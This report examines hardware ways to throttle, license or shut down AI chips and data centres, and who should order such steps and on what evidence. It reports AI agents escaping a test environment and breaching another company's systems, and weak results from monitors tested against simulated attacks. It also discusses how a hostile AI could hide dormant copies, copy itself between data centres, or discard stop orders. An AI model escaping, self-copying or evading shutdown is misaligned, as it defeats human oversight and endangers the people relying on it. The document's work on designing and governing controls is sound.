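# Who may trigger hardware intervention on AI systems, and when

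## What hardware intervention is, and the two questions it raises

Hardware intervention means slowing, limiting or stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system by acting on the chips, power supply or data centre it runs on. Developers also build safeguards into the software, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model or a user may find a way round them. Researchers and governments have considered hardware intervention mainly for two situations. In the first, a person or state uses AI for something dangerous or forbidden. In the second, called loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Both situations raise two questions: who may order an intervention, and when, meaning on what evidence.

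### Why hardware offers a hold on AI

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, need a great deal of computing power, or "compute", which comes from thousands of specialised chips working together. Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) why this matters to regulators. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and a large cluster of them draws enough electricity for outsiders to notice. Regulators can refuse someone access to chips, measure how much computing the chips do, and trace them back to a handful of manufacturers.

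That handful includes Nvidia for chip design, TSMC for fabrication and ASML for manufacturing equipment, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at these chips would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

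Ownership is concentrated too. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Much of it sits in very large sites. The biggest by compute, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. By September 2026, the database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

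So a government that could reach 86 sites could reach nearly half of the world's AI compute, but it would still miss more than half. A finished model also runs on far fewer chips than its training took, so a stolen or escaped copy could run at a much smaller site. Training may also spread out. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards.

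### From slowing a chip to destroying a data centre

Throttling, the mildest form of hardware intervention, slows an AI system without stopping it. The model takes longer to answer, or its operator switches to a weaker model that fits the reduced hardware. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) of Princeton University simulated controls that cut a chip's performance on AI work by up to 80%, and argued that the delay gives people time to investigate. Other work on the same chip may slow down a little. If the order was a mistake, someone lifts the limit, and the loss is a few hours of slower service.

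Letting an operating licence lapse is harsher. The licence is a cryptographic permission that a chip must renew to keep working. Without renewal, the chip stops or slows down. In one scheme that Ansari describes, it falls to 1% of its normal performance. A lapse affects everything the chip is doing, including harmless work, and takes effect only when the current licence expires.

One way of switching off chips completely is already routine. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account or withdraw its chips, which Ansari rates as deployable today. This stops that customer's work without interrupting other customers. But the customer may move to another provider, and the cloud company cannot shut off chips that a developer keeps on its own premises. An off-switch inside the chip would stay with the hardware wherever it went, but Ansari places that at the research stage.

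Cutting the power to a data centre stops every machine in it, including those of customers unconnected to the threat, but it is still a local measure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes by how much critical infrastructure they disrupt. The lowest class covers anything up to the loss of a single facility, and the middle class covers the shutdown of compute clusters, cloud regions and networks. The highest class is a widespread shutdown of power and production, which would likely affect billions of people by disrupting medical, food and water supplies. Gruetzemacher expects a jump between these classes, because an incident too big for one data centre probably involves many copies of a system, or many systems acting together, and closing two or three sites would seldom be enough.

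Hardware that has been physically destroyed cannot be switched back on. A tamper sensor could destroy a single chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Destroying a data centre means sabotage or attack, and Gruetzemacher mentions nuclear weapons and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses as conceivable ways to reach the top class. The largest data centres now take a little under two years to build from empty land, so the damage from a mistaken strike could last about that long.

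All five forms work only on machines that somebody has identified. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the "just switch it off" argument holds only if people recognise the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. These assumptions are reasonable for one model in one known building, but much less so once the activity spans several companies or other people and systems have acted on its output.

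### Five roles behind one switch

Discussions of "who controls the switch" tend to run together five different jobs:

- detecting the threat
- deciding to intervene
- holding the technical key that makes the intervention possible
- carrying out the order
- reviewing the decision and restoring service

A single body could do all five, but the way companies run AI today makes that unlikely. Suppose there were an emergency at Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic and which is the largest by power on Epoch AI's list of AI data centres. Anthropic's monitoring might catch a misbehaving model, or an outside company under attack might notice first. Anthropic could decide to stop the model, but a government might claim that decision for itself. Amazon controls the building and employs the people who can turn off the machines. If the chips needed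 licences to operate, whoever issued the licences could also stop them. Afterwards, a court or regulator might examine the order while engineers argued about when to restart.

This example is ordinary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own very large amounts of hardware, so the same company can both decide to intervene and have the means to carry it out.

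Whoever detects an incident may not know enough to order a hardware intervention. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As the law professor Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In those four days, Hugging Face could not have told anyone which chips to switch off. The same difficulty arose in a RAND exercise that simulated a meeting of senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who or what was behind the attack was a key need in shaping the response.

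There are good reasons to keep some of the jobs separate. For licensed chips, Sastry and colleagues suggested that a regulator could renew the licence while the chip producer administered it. They also argued against leaving access decisions to cloud companies, which earn money by granting access. Ma and Forzani separate detection from enforcement in the circuit itself. Their throttle would accept an order from any detector, as long as the order came through a trusted channel, and an order from outside the chip would need a cryptographic check. That check can establish who sent an order, but the people who decide and the people who review must judge whether the sender had good grounds.

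Restoring service is difficult. Gruetzemacher points out that a hostile AI system might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when it detects that the restrictions have eased. He therefore wants the threat eliminated before service is restored, and systems brought back in a diagnostic "safe mode". Whoever restores service needs evidence that the danger has gone, which may be harder to find than evidence that it was there.

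### False alarms and missed threats

A false alarm is an intervention without a real threat. A missed threat is a real threat that no one acted on in time. Perez illustrates both with the red stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But stopping an escalator for no reason can also injure people. The button has to be easy to press but hard to press wrongly, and these aims conflict even for a machine this simple.

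For AI, the conflict arises partly because harmless sessions can far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a monitor checks a million AI sessions, ten of which are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, so staff face about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. Staff can require stronger signs before acting, which removes most of the false alarms but also misses any of the nine real threats that showed only weak signs. A better detector can reduce both errors, but changing the threshold on the same detector reduces one only by increasing the other.

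Real detectors fall short of nine in ten. For its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. Half were never caught and only eight were caught every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Because the attacks were designed for the test, these results are weak evidence of how often real threats get through. Detection from outside is even less well understood. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other heavy computing for AI training, so nobody can say how many false alarms a regulator relying on power monitoring should expect.

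The right threshold also depends on how much harm the response itself does. Say an intervention does harm *C* whether or not the threat is real, and prevents harm *H* if it is. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, acting is worthwhile on average when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If throttling does a thousandth of the harm it would prevent, a chance just above one in a thousand is enough. If shutting down a power grid does half as much harm as the catastrophe it would prevent, the threat has to be more likely than not. This calculation assumes that the intervention works and that someone can estimate *p*. For a kind of threat nobody has seen before, that estimate may be close to a guess. Throttling also prevents less harm than a shutdown, since it mostly delays the threat.

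Gruetzemacher regards automatic triggers as generally unsuitable for the most severe class of measures, because a false positive would be a disaster, and asks for extremely high-confidence verification and the highest level of political authorisation. But Gruetzemacher also concedes that such confidence is unlikely to come quickly. The emergencies that might justify cutting off a country's power are also the ones most likely to develop faster than the people responsible can approve it.

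So far, inaction has been more common than intervention. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained for analysis. Most of these involved harms such as deepfakes and fraud rather than a runaway model in a data centre, so they are weak evidence about hardware. The reasons for inaction are still informative, because harms like deepfakes mostly continued for lack of legal authority to step in, while physical harms and those involving AI agents acting on their own mostly continued for lack of technical means. For the gravest cases, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear point at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

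### How the debate began

Much of the current debate dates from February 2024, when Sastry and 18 co-authors from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes published their survey. One of the many ideas it described was remote enforcement, in which a modified chip would prove to a regulator that its operator was using it legitimately, and would slow down or stop working if the operator broke the rules. The survey called such mechanisms highly speculative and suggested them as directions for research.

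Sastry and colleagues also warned that remote enforcement "may only be warranted if the expected harm from AI is extremely high". They were concerned that the ability to disable chips remotely is itself a weakness. Criminals or hostile states could seize it, a government could abuse it, and a misaligned AI system could use it against the computers people depend on. In the sum above, this risk therefore counts from the day the switch exists, even if nobody ever has reason to use it.

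They also considered spreading the power among several parties, so that a large training run could start only with a cryptographic signature from each. Nuclear weapons have locks that work on a similar principle. Requiring every signature would prevent one party from acting alone, but it would also give every party a veto, and they thought that could concentrate power as easily as disperse it.

Later plans were more ambitious. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically once they passed a set threshold. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani wrote that the AI safety community had been discussing "when to trigger hardware intervention and who holds the privilege", while the mechanism remained an open question for chip architects. They tried to design the mechanism and did not try to answer the other two questions.

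Governments and companies have since had to answer them in practice, sometimes by cutting off access to a model without touching a chip. The authority at stake is much the same, and eight points allow a comparison between one arrangement and another:

- Holder: which person or body has the authority to order the intervention, whoever carries it out?
- Trigger condition: what event or evidence must be present before the holder may act?
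- Standard of proof: how sure must the holder be that the threat is real?
- Severity: how far may the response go, from throttling to destruction?
- Speed: how long does it take to get from the first warning to the intervention?
- Review: who can challenge or overturn the order, and how soon?
- Restoration: who decides that service may resume, and what must they establish first?
- Guard against misuse: what prevents the holder, a thief or an AI system from using the power wrongly?

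## Chips that run only while licensed, by one issuer or several

Whoever signs the renewals of a chip's operating licence can stop the chip by refusing to sign. They do not need to reach the chip or know where it is, so a licence can work against a thief, a smuggler or an owner who refuses to cooperate. However, a chip can also stop when nobody has decided to stop it.

### What the chip checks and who signs

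*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module for every high-performance AI chip in a data centre. The module would check that the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) is valid and up to date and, if the rules require a licence, that the licence is current. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence key periodically.

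That same month the research organisation RAND described a similar scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. It is called offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without a live connection to the issuer. O'Gara and colleagues break the scheme down into a licence, which sets how much work the chip may do; a meter, which counts that work as time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory; and a throttling action, which shuts the chip down or slows it when the allowance runs out.

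Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that a firmware update could add to chips already in use. It works in five steps:

1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to the regulator and applies for a licence. The regulator may also ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file with its private key. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
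3. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the identity number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
4. If everything matches, the chip records the licence as used and begins work, subtracting clock cycles from the allowance as it goes.
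5. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute until one arrives.

The identity number prevents an owner from unlocking a thousand chips with one licence. The licence number prevents reuse, and the signature prevents forgery.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A chip running at one to two billion cycles a second would use these up in about six to twelve days, so a regulator who refused the next licence might wait more than a week for the chip to stop. An owner with a stock of unused licences could keep the chip running longer. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

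The chip's memory also limits how short a licence can be. The safest way to record a used licence is to blow a microscopic fuse, which no one can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With 100 fuses, one per licence, and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days.

Even a regulator that signs every licence depends on the manufacturer for the chip to enforce them. The manufacturer signs the firmware, which contains both the licence check and the public key the chip uses to recognise the regulator. Anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key, or gets an employee to misuse it, can produce firmware that ignores licences.

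### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker with physical access to a chip has to defeat a firmware check only once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block independently controls a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or data routing.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. If the authoriser approves, they return a signed licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuit, adds the permitted amount to its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, which makes the whole chip's output faulty.

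The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. A public key can check signatures but not make them, so the main design leaves no secret on the chip for a thief to extract. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits right beside them. Petrie's main concern was a clandestine project with $1 billion to spend on unlocking 10,000 chips or more; a hostile state would be harder to stop. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

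Signing the licences would be a much bigger job. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. Only software could issue that many. The officials in charge would decide nothing on an ordinary day. In an emergency, somebody would still have to notice the danger, and the officials would have to tell the software to stop signing licences for some or all of the chips.

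*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), produced for ARIA, a British government research funder, proposed a more selective device called the flexHEG. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure. Because it would have access to everything going in and out, it could apply rules to particular kinds of work, such as blocking training runs above a set amount of compute or requiring a licence only for very large runs.

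A rule like that applies to every owner and needs no decision at the time. A licence lets its issuer single out one owner for reasons the chip cannot observe, such as a failed audit.

FlexHEGs could contain other off-switches. The guarantee processor might block the chip unless its owner installed a firmware update every three months or so, which would give whoever signs the updates power over the chip. Chips might also have to prove their location by exchanging signals with trusted servers, and the operator of those servers could then disable a chip by not replying to it. But the designers keep the tamper response, which could destroy the chip, separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

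### What engineers have built so far

Companies already sell hardware that needs a licence. Intel On Demand, for example, requires customers to buy licences to unlock some of a chip's functions. CNAS also points to related security features in everyday use. The iPhone has on-chip checks that keep out unauthorised apps, and Google uses similar ones to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's H100 checks its firmware when it starts and rejects outdated versions. Petrie concluded from the public documentation that the H100 probably has the essential features for firmware licensing, though it may have little spare memory for recording used licences.

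In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated a related scheme that used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict the use of an AI model, as Wired (2024) reported. The scheme controlled a model on a general-purpose processor and did not show an AI chip that stops without a licence.

The stronger mechanisms exist only as designs. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept in firmware would take three months and a more robust version six months. But in April 2026 Ansari still listed embedded off-switches among the mechanisms without a working prototype, and found no prototype of multi-party control. CNAS estimated that securing the hardware would take 18 months to four years. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take another four years to become widespread. On these figures, a programme that started now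 would need five and a half to eight years.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches and three include offline licensing. One proposal has both, so six of the eight include at least one.

### Stopping by default and stopping by command

Chips that run only while licensed stop if nobody renews the licence. Suspending a cloud customer's account or cutting the power also stops chips, but the chips keep running until the cloud company or an engineer acts.

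Petrie and colleagues consider licensing the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a signal to stop, but cannot forge a licence. Similarly, an AI system that had taken over a data centre's control software could discard a stop order but could not sign its own licence.

| Event | Chip that needs a licence | Chip that needs a stop order |
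|---|---|---|
| The holder does nothing | Stops when its allowance runs out | Keeps running |
| The connection to the holder fails | Stops unless a licence arrives another way | Keeps running, and no order can reach it |
| The owner blocks the holder's messages | Stops when its allowance runs out | Keeps running |
| The holder loses the key | Stops for good unless there is a backup | Keeps running, and the holder cannot stop it |
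| A thief copies the key | The thief can keep chips running | The thief can stop chips |

A thief who copies a licensing key can keep forbidden chips running but cannot stop anyone else's, because the rightful holder can still sign their licenses. To stop chips, an attacker has to destroy the key, cut the connection or coerce the holder. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft does not expose every batch.

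Petrie proposes handling network failures by issuing licences that last for days, which leaves time to deliver new ones by satellite or on a storage device. But this also delays a justified stop. A chip that always has three days' allowance in reserve will survive any outage shorter than three days, but will also run for at least three days after the issuer decides to stop it. Within a single licensing scheme, the issuer cannot shorten that delay without also shortening the outage the chip can survive.

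Even a long reserve is lost in a power cut, because every block in the embedded design returns to zero when the chip loses power. A data centre recovering from a blackout would therefore need new licences for all its chips before it could do any work. If its connection to the authoriser were also down, the site would stay idle after the electricity came back.

A command is faster and simpler than a licence when the building is known and its operator cooperates. Koopmanschap and Barten note that when every chip sits in a monitored facility, the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. Licences are more useful when the chips are hidden or the danger develops slowly. One of Petrie's examples is a frontier laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to design bioweapons. Stopping such work worldwide within a week could still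 prevent a great deal of harm. An AI system copying itself between data centres might need only hours. If nothing alerts the automated signing service, it will keep renewing the licences of the chips that the system is using.

Coercion is harder to guard against than an outage, because the coerced issuer's equipment still works. A government could order an issuer to stop signing for a rival's chips, or an issuer could face a criminal's threats against its staff. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more extreme case. A state finds a way to bypass the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's, so other countries' chips lock down while its own keep running.

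The owner of a stopped chip can't tell whether the cause was a cut cable, a strike at the issuer's office or a deliberate refusal. Review is difficult because a refusal, unlike a command, may leave no record that someone can challenge. Petrie and colleagues point out that it is easy to prove a licence was issued, since the licence itself is the proof, but technically harder to prove that an authority has not issued one. Unless the law requires the issuer to record and explain each refusal, an owner might not know whom to appeal against.

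Chips could keep a baseline set of permissions even after losing their licence, which would limit the damage from the loss. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights. Small clusters could always run, and so could particular models that an authority had approved as safe. A hospital using an approved model would then be unaffected by a lost key or a dispute between governments. However, nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a mistake in it might be permanent. If an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, owners who hadn't updated could keep running it without a licence.

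### Requiring several signatures

The examples so far assume one issuer. Sastry and colleagues compared their plan for shared control of large training runs to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that several authorised people must open together. The locks reduce the risk that one person's error or malice leads to a launch, and make it clearer who is responsible.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fits an operating licence less well. A nuclear weapon normally stays locked, so a missing signature on an ordinary day disrupts nothing, whereas data-centre chips are normally running and a missing signature interrupts whatever people are using them for. The proposal to divide control over training runs is closer to the nuclear case, because a refusal there mostly delays a project that has not started.

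Petrie wants several signatures for security. If two-thirds of a group of regulators must sign each licence, as the 2024 design suggests, a single stolen key is not enough to forge a licence. The flexHEG proposals focus more on who holds power. Under them, a chip might run with a licence from any one government in a group, or it might need signatures from a majority or from all of them.

The number of signatures a chip needs to run determines how many key holders it takes to stop it. If *k* of *n* holders must sign, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chip by refusing. With five holders, one refusal is enough if all five must sign, but all five must refuse if any single signature will do. "Everyone must agree" can therefore describe two opposite arrangements, depending on whether everyone must agree to run the chip or to stop it.

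A high *k* also protects against theft, because a thief needs *k* keys to forge a licence. But it makes the scheme more vulnerable to lost keys. One permanently lost key disables a chip that needs all five signatures, whereas a chip that needs only three can survive the loss of two keys.

### A worked example with five holders

Suppose five holders decide independently whether to renew a licence. Each wrongly refuses 5% of the time when there is no emergency and rightly refuses 90% of the time when there is one. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how such holders would behave.

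If one refusal stops the chip, a wrongful stop occurs unless all five holders sign. The chance that all five sign is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77.4%, so the chance of a wrongful stop is 22.6%. For the other rules, the chance of a wrongful stop is the sum of the probabilities of each number of refusals that would stop the chip. For example, the probability of exactly three wrongful refusals is 10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup>, because there are ten ways to choose three holders out of five.

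| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop | Wrongful stops | Real emergencies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

A single holder with the same habits would wrongly stop the chip 5% of the time and catch 90% of emergencies. Requiring three refusals out of five improves both figures because independent holders rarely make mistakes at the same time. This advantage largely disappears at either end of the table. If one refusal is enough, the most nervous holder decides. If all five must refuse, the chip keeps running in two out of five emergencies because at least one holder keeps signing.

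These percentages apply to each decision, and a licence must be renewed many times. At 0.12% per renewal, monthly renewals give a 1.4% chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year. Daily renewals raise that to about one in three, if each day's mistakes are independent of the last. Holders who renewed daily would need an error rate much lower than 5%, which is another reason to leave routine signing to software.

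The larger problem is that the table assumes the holders are independent of one another. If all five rely on the same alarm, and it gives a false warning 5% of the time, wrongful stops occur 5% of the time under every rule in the table. If the alarm misses one emergency in ten, the holders also miss one in ten under every rule. Partial dependence causes many of the same errors. Suppose a shared alarm leads all five to refuse wrongly 2% of the time, while their other mistakes remain independent and each holder's total stays at 5%. If a stop requires three refusals, wrongful stops rise from 0.12% to about 2%.

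Political pressure works the same way. If three of the five holders are agencies of one government, or of countries that depend on it for their defence, that government alone can stop the chip under the three-refusal rule. Pressure can also prevent a justified stop, because holders who all fear blame for shutting down an important industry may sign during an emergency. Five signatures add protection only if the signatories have different sources of information, interests and people to answer to.

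### Who might sign

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority" and treats its custody as a basic assumption of the system. The key might belong to a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholders' representatives who must act together. The hardware can count computation and enforce a limit, but it cannot judge whether someone has suffered harm, so the keyholders must make that judgement.

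A manufacturer knows the chips and already runs the servers that deliver firmware, so it could act quickly and would need little new equipment. But Petrie argues that manufacturers should probably not make licensing decisions, because refusing a customer could bring them bad publicity. They also sign the firmware, so their signature on each licence would add less protection than an outside party's.

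A regulator has clearer legal authority. It could inspect a data centre before renewing its licences and refuse to license any chips it could not find. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body set quotas and issue licences according to current risk and compliance with safety rules. But a regulator acting alone can be wrong, slow or subject to orders from its government. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets another country disable their chips.

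Sastry and colleagues suggest independent auditors as further signatories. An auditor might notice a technical fault that a regulator had missed, but would need detailed knowledge of the training run, some of it commercially secret. Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility of cryptographic proofs that establish particular facts about a run without revealing the rest. A signatory who saw only those facts could not judge dangers that the proofs were not designed to cover.

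Rival states would be the most independent signatories, but also the most likely to refuse to sign as a bargaining tactic. If every state must sign, each can threaten to shut down the others' industries. If any one signature is enough, no state has to fear that its rivals will switch off its chips, but a government whose own laboratory has lost control of a model can keep the model running against everyone else's advice. A majority rule avoids both problems, but a majority could combine against one member. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

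Aarne and Petrie suggest that changing the rules built into flexHEGs should require every major state or bloc to sign, while a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the existing rules. A disagreement would then leave the old rules in force and the chips running. Requiring unanimity for rule changes lets the most risk-tolerant state block a new restriction, whereas requiring it for each licence would let the most cautious state stop the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise allows different kinds of update to need approval from different parties.

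A group of states could also abuse the power to extend the rules by agreeing to stricter rules in public, secretly extending the old ones, and running some of their data centres under those. One possible remedy is to keep each state's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. They also consider accepting the veto as it is, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should need everyone's consent. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only the chips used for research and development, so that a dispute could not interrupt services that people already relied on.

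Sastry and colleagues do not include courts in their list of possible signatories. A judge would be less dependent on the government than a regulator is, and could require evidence and hear the owner's side. But a court could not consider every routine renewal, and in an emergency a hearing might take too long. A court would be more useful as a reviewer, with the power to order a key holder to resume signing after an unjustified refusal. It could order only key holders within its jurisdiction, however. If a licence needed three signatures and two of the keys were held abroad, an owner could win the case and still be unable to run the chip.

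## Slowing AI chips in proportion to an uncertain threat

A regulator who controls a chip through its licence can either sign the licence or refuse. Ma, Forzani, Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff designed an option between the two because they think each existing safeguard depends on an assumption that may not hold. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests assumes the model will comply. Limiting the files and tools it can reach assumes a person oversees how it uses them. But an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, needs broad access to be useful, and it can misuse that access. Export controls and licences assume the danger comes from someone who should not have the chip. A full shutdown assumes the threat is "certain and severe".

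Few threats are clear at first. An agent that copies its own files might be escaping, or it might be making a backup. Shutting down the chip would interrupt everyone using it, perhaps for nothing. Ma and Forzani propose slowing the chip instead, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the threat is. They reason that an AI system is more dangerous when it is more capable and works faster, and that both capability and speed depend on hardware.

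Most emergency plans don't include slowing the system down as a middle step. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six escalating responses to an out-of-control system, from monitoring, through shutting down the model, to cutting a data centre off from the electricity grid. None of them slows the system down. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, does discuss proportion, advising officials to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident. Throttling doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't halt the incident. The case for throttling depends on matching the response to the likelihood of a threat as well as its size.

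### Four ways to slow a chip

All four of the Princeton controls act on memory. An AI chip can calculate faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs, so it keeps recently used data close to its processing cores. The L2 cache serves all the cores. Each core also has its own small, very fast store, called shared memory because many strands of work inside the core use it at once.

- Cache size: this control closes part of the L2 cache to new data, so the chip has to go back to its slower main memory more often.
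- Cache delay: this one holds each request for a set time before the cache deals with it.
- Cache bandwidth: here the chip limits how often the cache can send a reply.
- Shared memory access: a core can normally read from 32 sections of its shared memory at the same moment. The control makes sections take turns, so that at the deepest setting only four can respond at once.

The best control depends on what the model is doing. When it reads a prompt, it processes many words together and reuses the same data, so a cache too small to hold that data slows it badly. Extra delay has little effect, because the chip can do other calculations while it waits.

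The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a lot of data but little calculation. The chip soon has no other calculations to run while it waits for data, so a delay in the cache slows the whole process. The size of the cache has almost no effect on speed.

### Results from a simulated chip

Ma and Forzani tested the controls on a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2020. They ran the routines that take up most of a language model's computing time, in the shapes used by three openly available models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They cut each resource in steps to one eighth of normal, or raised the delay to eight times normal. The table shows the loss of speed at the deepest setting for one representative routine from each stage.

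| Control | Loss of speed, reading a prompt | Loss of speed, generating text | Added flip-flops | Clock cycles to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | about 80,000 |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | no figure |
| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Shared memory access | 63% | 17% | none | about 5,000 |

An 80% loss of speed means the work takes five times as long. The researchers found much the same pattern when they added up simulated running times for the main operations of all three models. Combining two controls usually slowed the work less than their separate effects would suggest, because both created the same bottleneck.

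Together, the four controls would need only 26,200 flip-flops, each storing a single bit, on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Each control switches in one clock cycle, but the slowdown takes longer to settle. Cache size takes the longest, at 80,000 cycles, because data already in the closed-off part stays usable until the chip replaces it. That is about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed (the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds is an arithmetic error). Either way, people would take far longer to decide whether to give the order than the chip would take to carry it out.

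Ma and Forzani also tested six programs unrelated to language models, from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. Most slowed much less than the AI work. The exception was FDTD3d, a scientific program that also relies on shared memory. Switching off processing cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. Slowing the clock of the chip's internal network reduced prompt-reading speed by 87%, more than any of the four controls did, but the researchers set clock controls aside because these were less selective.

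The controls are selective only between AI and other software, which doesn't help much in a data centre that runs only AI. They cannot distinguish a dangerous AI session from a harmless one. In the whole-model simulations of text generation, the chip handled 128 requests together, so slowing one from a dangerous agent would also slow the other 127. The shared memory control is a partial remedy because it can slow some cores and leave the rest at full speed. But the operator would have to know which cores the suspect session was using, and could substantially slow only the session's prompt reading.

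An AI system is unlikely to get round the limits by rewriting its routines to use less memory, because the routines in the study already adapt to the hardware, and Ma and Forzani think little room for improvement remains. Adding chips is more likely to work. A developer with spare chips could spread the work over five times as many and recover much of the lost speed, at least for work that divides easily. An order that covered only the original chips would then achieve little.

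Nobody has yet built a chip with these controls. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), the undergraduate thesis that introduced the shared memory idea, comes closest, with a circuit-level design for that one control. Ansari judges that remote slowing of chips still needs research and development. Ma and Forzani expect the results to carry over to newer chips, which rely even more on memory, although the order of the controls might change.

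### Decisions the hardware leaves to people

The Princeton design leaves detection to others. A detector on the chip would require better methods of reading a model's internal workings than researchers have now. Without such a detector, a "trusted authority" outside the chip would send a signed order.

Ma and Forzani don't specify who that authority should be or what evidence it would need. They also set no thresholds linking a level of suspicion to a particular cut in speed, and they don't say when the limit should be lifted. The controls have up to eight settings each, and the best choice among them depends on how much prompt reading and text generation the chip is doing at the time. Whoever uses them therefore needs more information than someone deciding only whether to flip an on/off switch.

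### When to throttle and when to stop

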